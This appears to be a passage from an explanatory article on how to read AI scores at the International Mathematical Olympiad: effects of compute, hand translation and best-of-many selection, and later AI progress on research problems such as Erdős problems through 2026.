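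Models grade more reliably when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that the best cheap open models match leading models at this task for 1 to 10% of the cost. Requiring several judges to agree reduces the number of incorrect proofs accepted, while a majority vote accepts more of the correct ones and ranks proofs better. The number of complete solutions is therefore a safer basis for comparing years than a total that includes many partial marks.

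### Time, tools and the number of attempts

The IMO's president cautioned in 2025 that the organisers could not verify the computing power or human involvement behind the AI results, according to an AFP report in Courthouse News. A written proof does not show how much of either went into it.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, argued that a score's meaning depends partly on the conditions under which it was achieved. In his view, a tool's ability may vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it gets and with how its users report the results. He illustrated this by imagining changes to the students' exam, most of which have a parallel in the AI results.

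| Change to the students' exam | Similar AI results |
|---|---|
| Several days instead of four and a half hours | AlphaProof in 2024, Seed-Prover in 2025 |
| The team leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form | Hand translations into formal language in 2024 and 2025 |
| Calculators and reference works | Python for RedNote, algebra software for Huawei |
| Students work together and share ideas | Gemini Deep Think's parallel solutions |
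| The leader submits only the best of several solutions | NVIDIA's choice from hundreds of drafts |

The last change alone can have a large effect. Suppose a student solves a hard problem one time in ten. If six equally good students try it independently and their team leader can recognise a correct solution, the chance of submitting one is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With 32 attempts, the chance is 97%. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* makes a similar comparison and concludes that students' scores would probably rise too if their solutions were selected this way.

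The rise from 28 to 42 can't be attributed entirely to extra help, because between 2024 and 2025 Google's system stopped needing three days, hand translation or Lean. How much computing power replaced them is unknown, so the two results can't show whether the technology became more efficient.

By 2026, a perfect score no longer required hundreds of chips or a large pool of drafts. In unofficial tests that year, Claude Opus 5 solved all six problems without tools or a harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 for $3.23 on its best run in Cline's test.

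Selective reporting is harder to correct for. The IMO publishes every student's marks, while a company can withhold a poor result. Without a full list of AI entrants, each year's best total shows what the strongest announced system could do, but not how well AI systems did on average. Chen considers medal comparisons between people and computers more distracting than helpful, and advises readers to look at the problems and solutions instead.

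### From olympiad problems to research

An IMO problem has a solution that a student can find and write down in a few hours, and the contestants know this. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares contest mathematics to chess, because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of past problems to train on. Research differs in five ways:

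- A solution may not exist, or may need methods that nobody has invented. Some statements, such as the continuum hypothesis about sizes of infinite sets, can't be settled from the standard axioms at all.
- A technique that solved one problem often doesn't work on the next.
- The work can take months or years, and one wrong lemma can ruin everything built on it.
- It is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress.
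- Published papers contain errors and usually leave out the failed attempts.

After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI saw little evidence of new abilities, and the volunteer grader warned against drawing broader conclusions from the scores. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had proved several Erdős problems, though most were fairly easy and one had appeared on a 2012 selection test for the Chinese IMO team. In May, an internal OpenAI model used methods from algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Claude Fable 5 helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain polynomial maps always have a polynomial inverse. In November, L. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude, announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers.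 Liu puts the proof at about 17 million lines, over 4,000 times the length of Seed-Prover's longest proofs from the 2025 IMO.

The olympiad scores showed that AI was improving at mathematics, but not how quickly. Someone extrapolating from 28 and 35 points would have expected 42 in 2026, with no reason to expect a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later. The doubts of 2025 were reasonable as a judgement of that year's exam, since five solutions of a few pages each could not demonstrate an ability to do research, but they were a poor guide to how soon AI would gain that ability.

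The ability to write and check a long prose proof evidently carried over from the contest to some research. OpenAI said that its work on the First Proof research problems built on its IMO result, and Google based its research agent Aletheia on Gemini Deep Think. Liu reports that assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of the ten First Proof problems, and that the agent solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700.

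A perfect IMO score is still a weak predictor of how a model will do on a particular research problem. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 in several tests, but the strongest setting of its web interface gave an incomplete answer to a question about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. In Rethlas, a harness from Liu's research group, the same model found a counterexample in just under five hours. Checking research is also harder than checking contest proofs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a number theory manuscript over 12 rounds of review, but the group's checking agent, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. Liu has a stake in these harnesses, and the examples are selected, but they show that models with top contest scores can fail at research tasks that current systems can complete.

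Newer tests avoid some of these difficulties. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant Erdős problems released in September 2026, all of which were open in August. The problems come with Lean statements, so a program can check the proofs, and every system has the same fixed budget. Because the problems stay the same, a later system's score can be compared with an earlier one's, at least until solutions appear in the training data.
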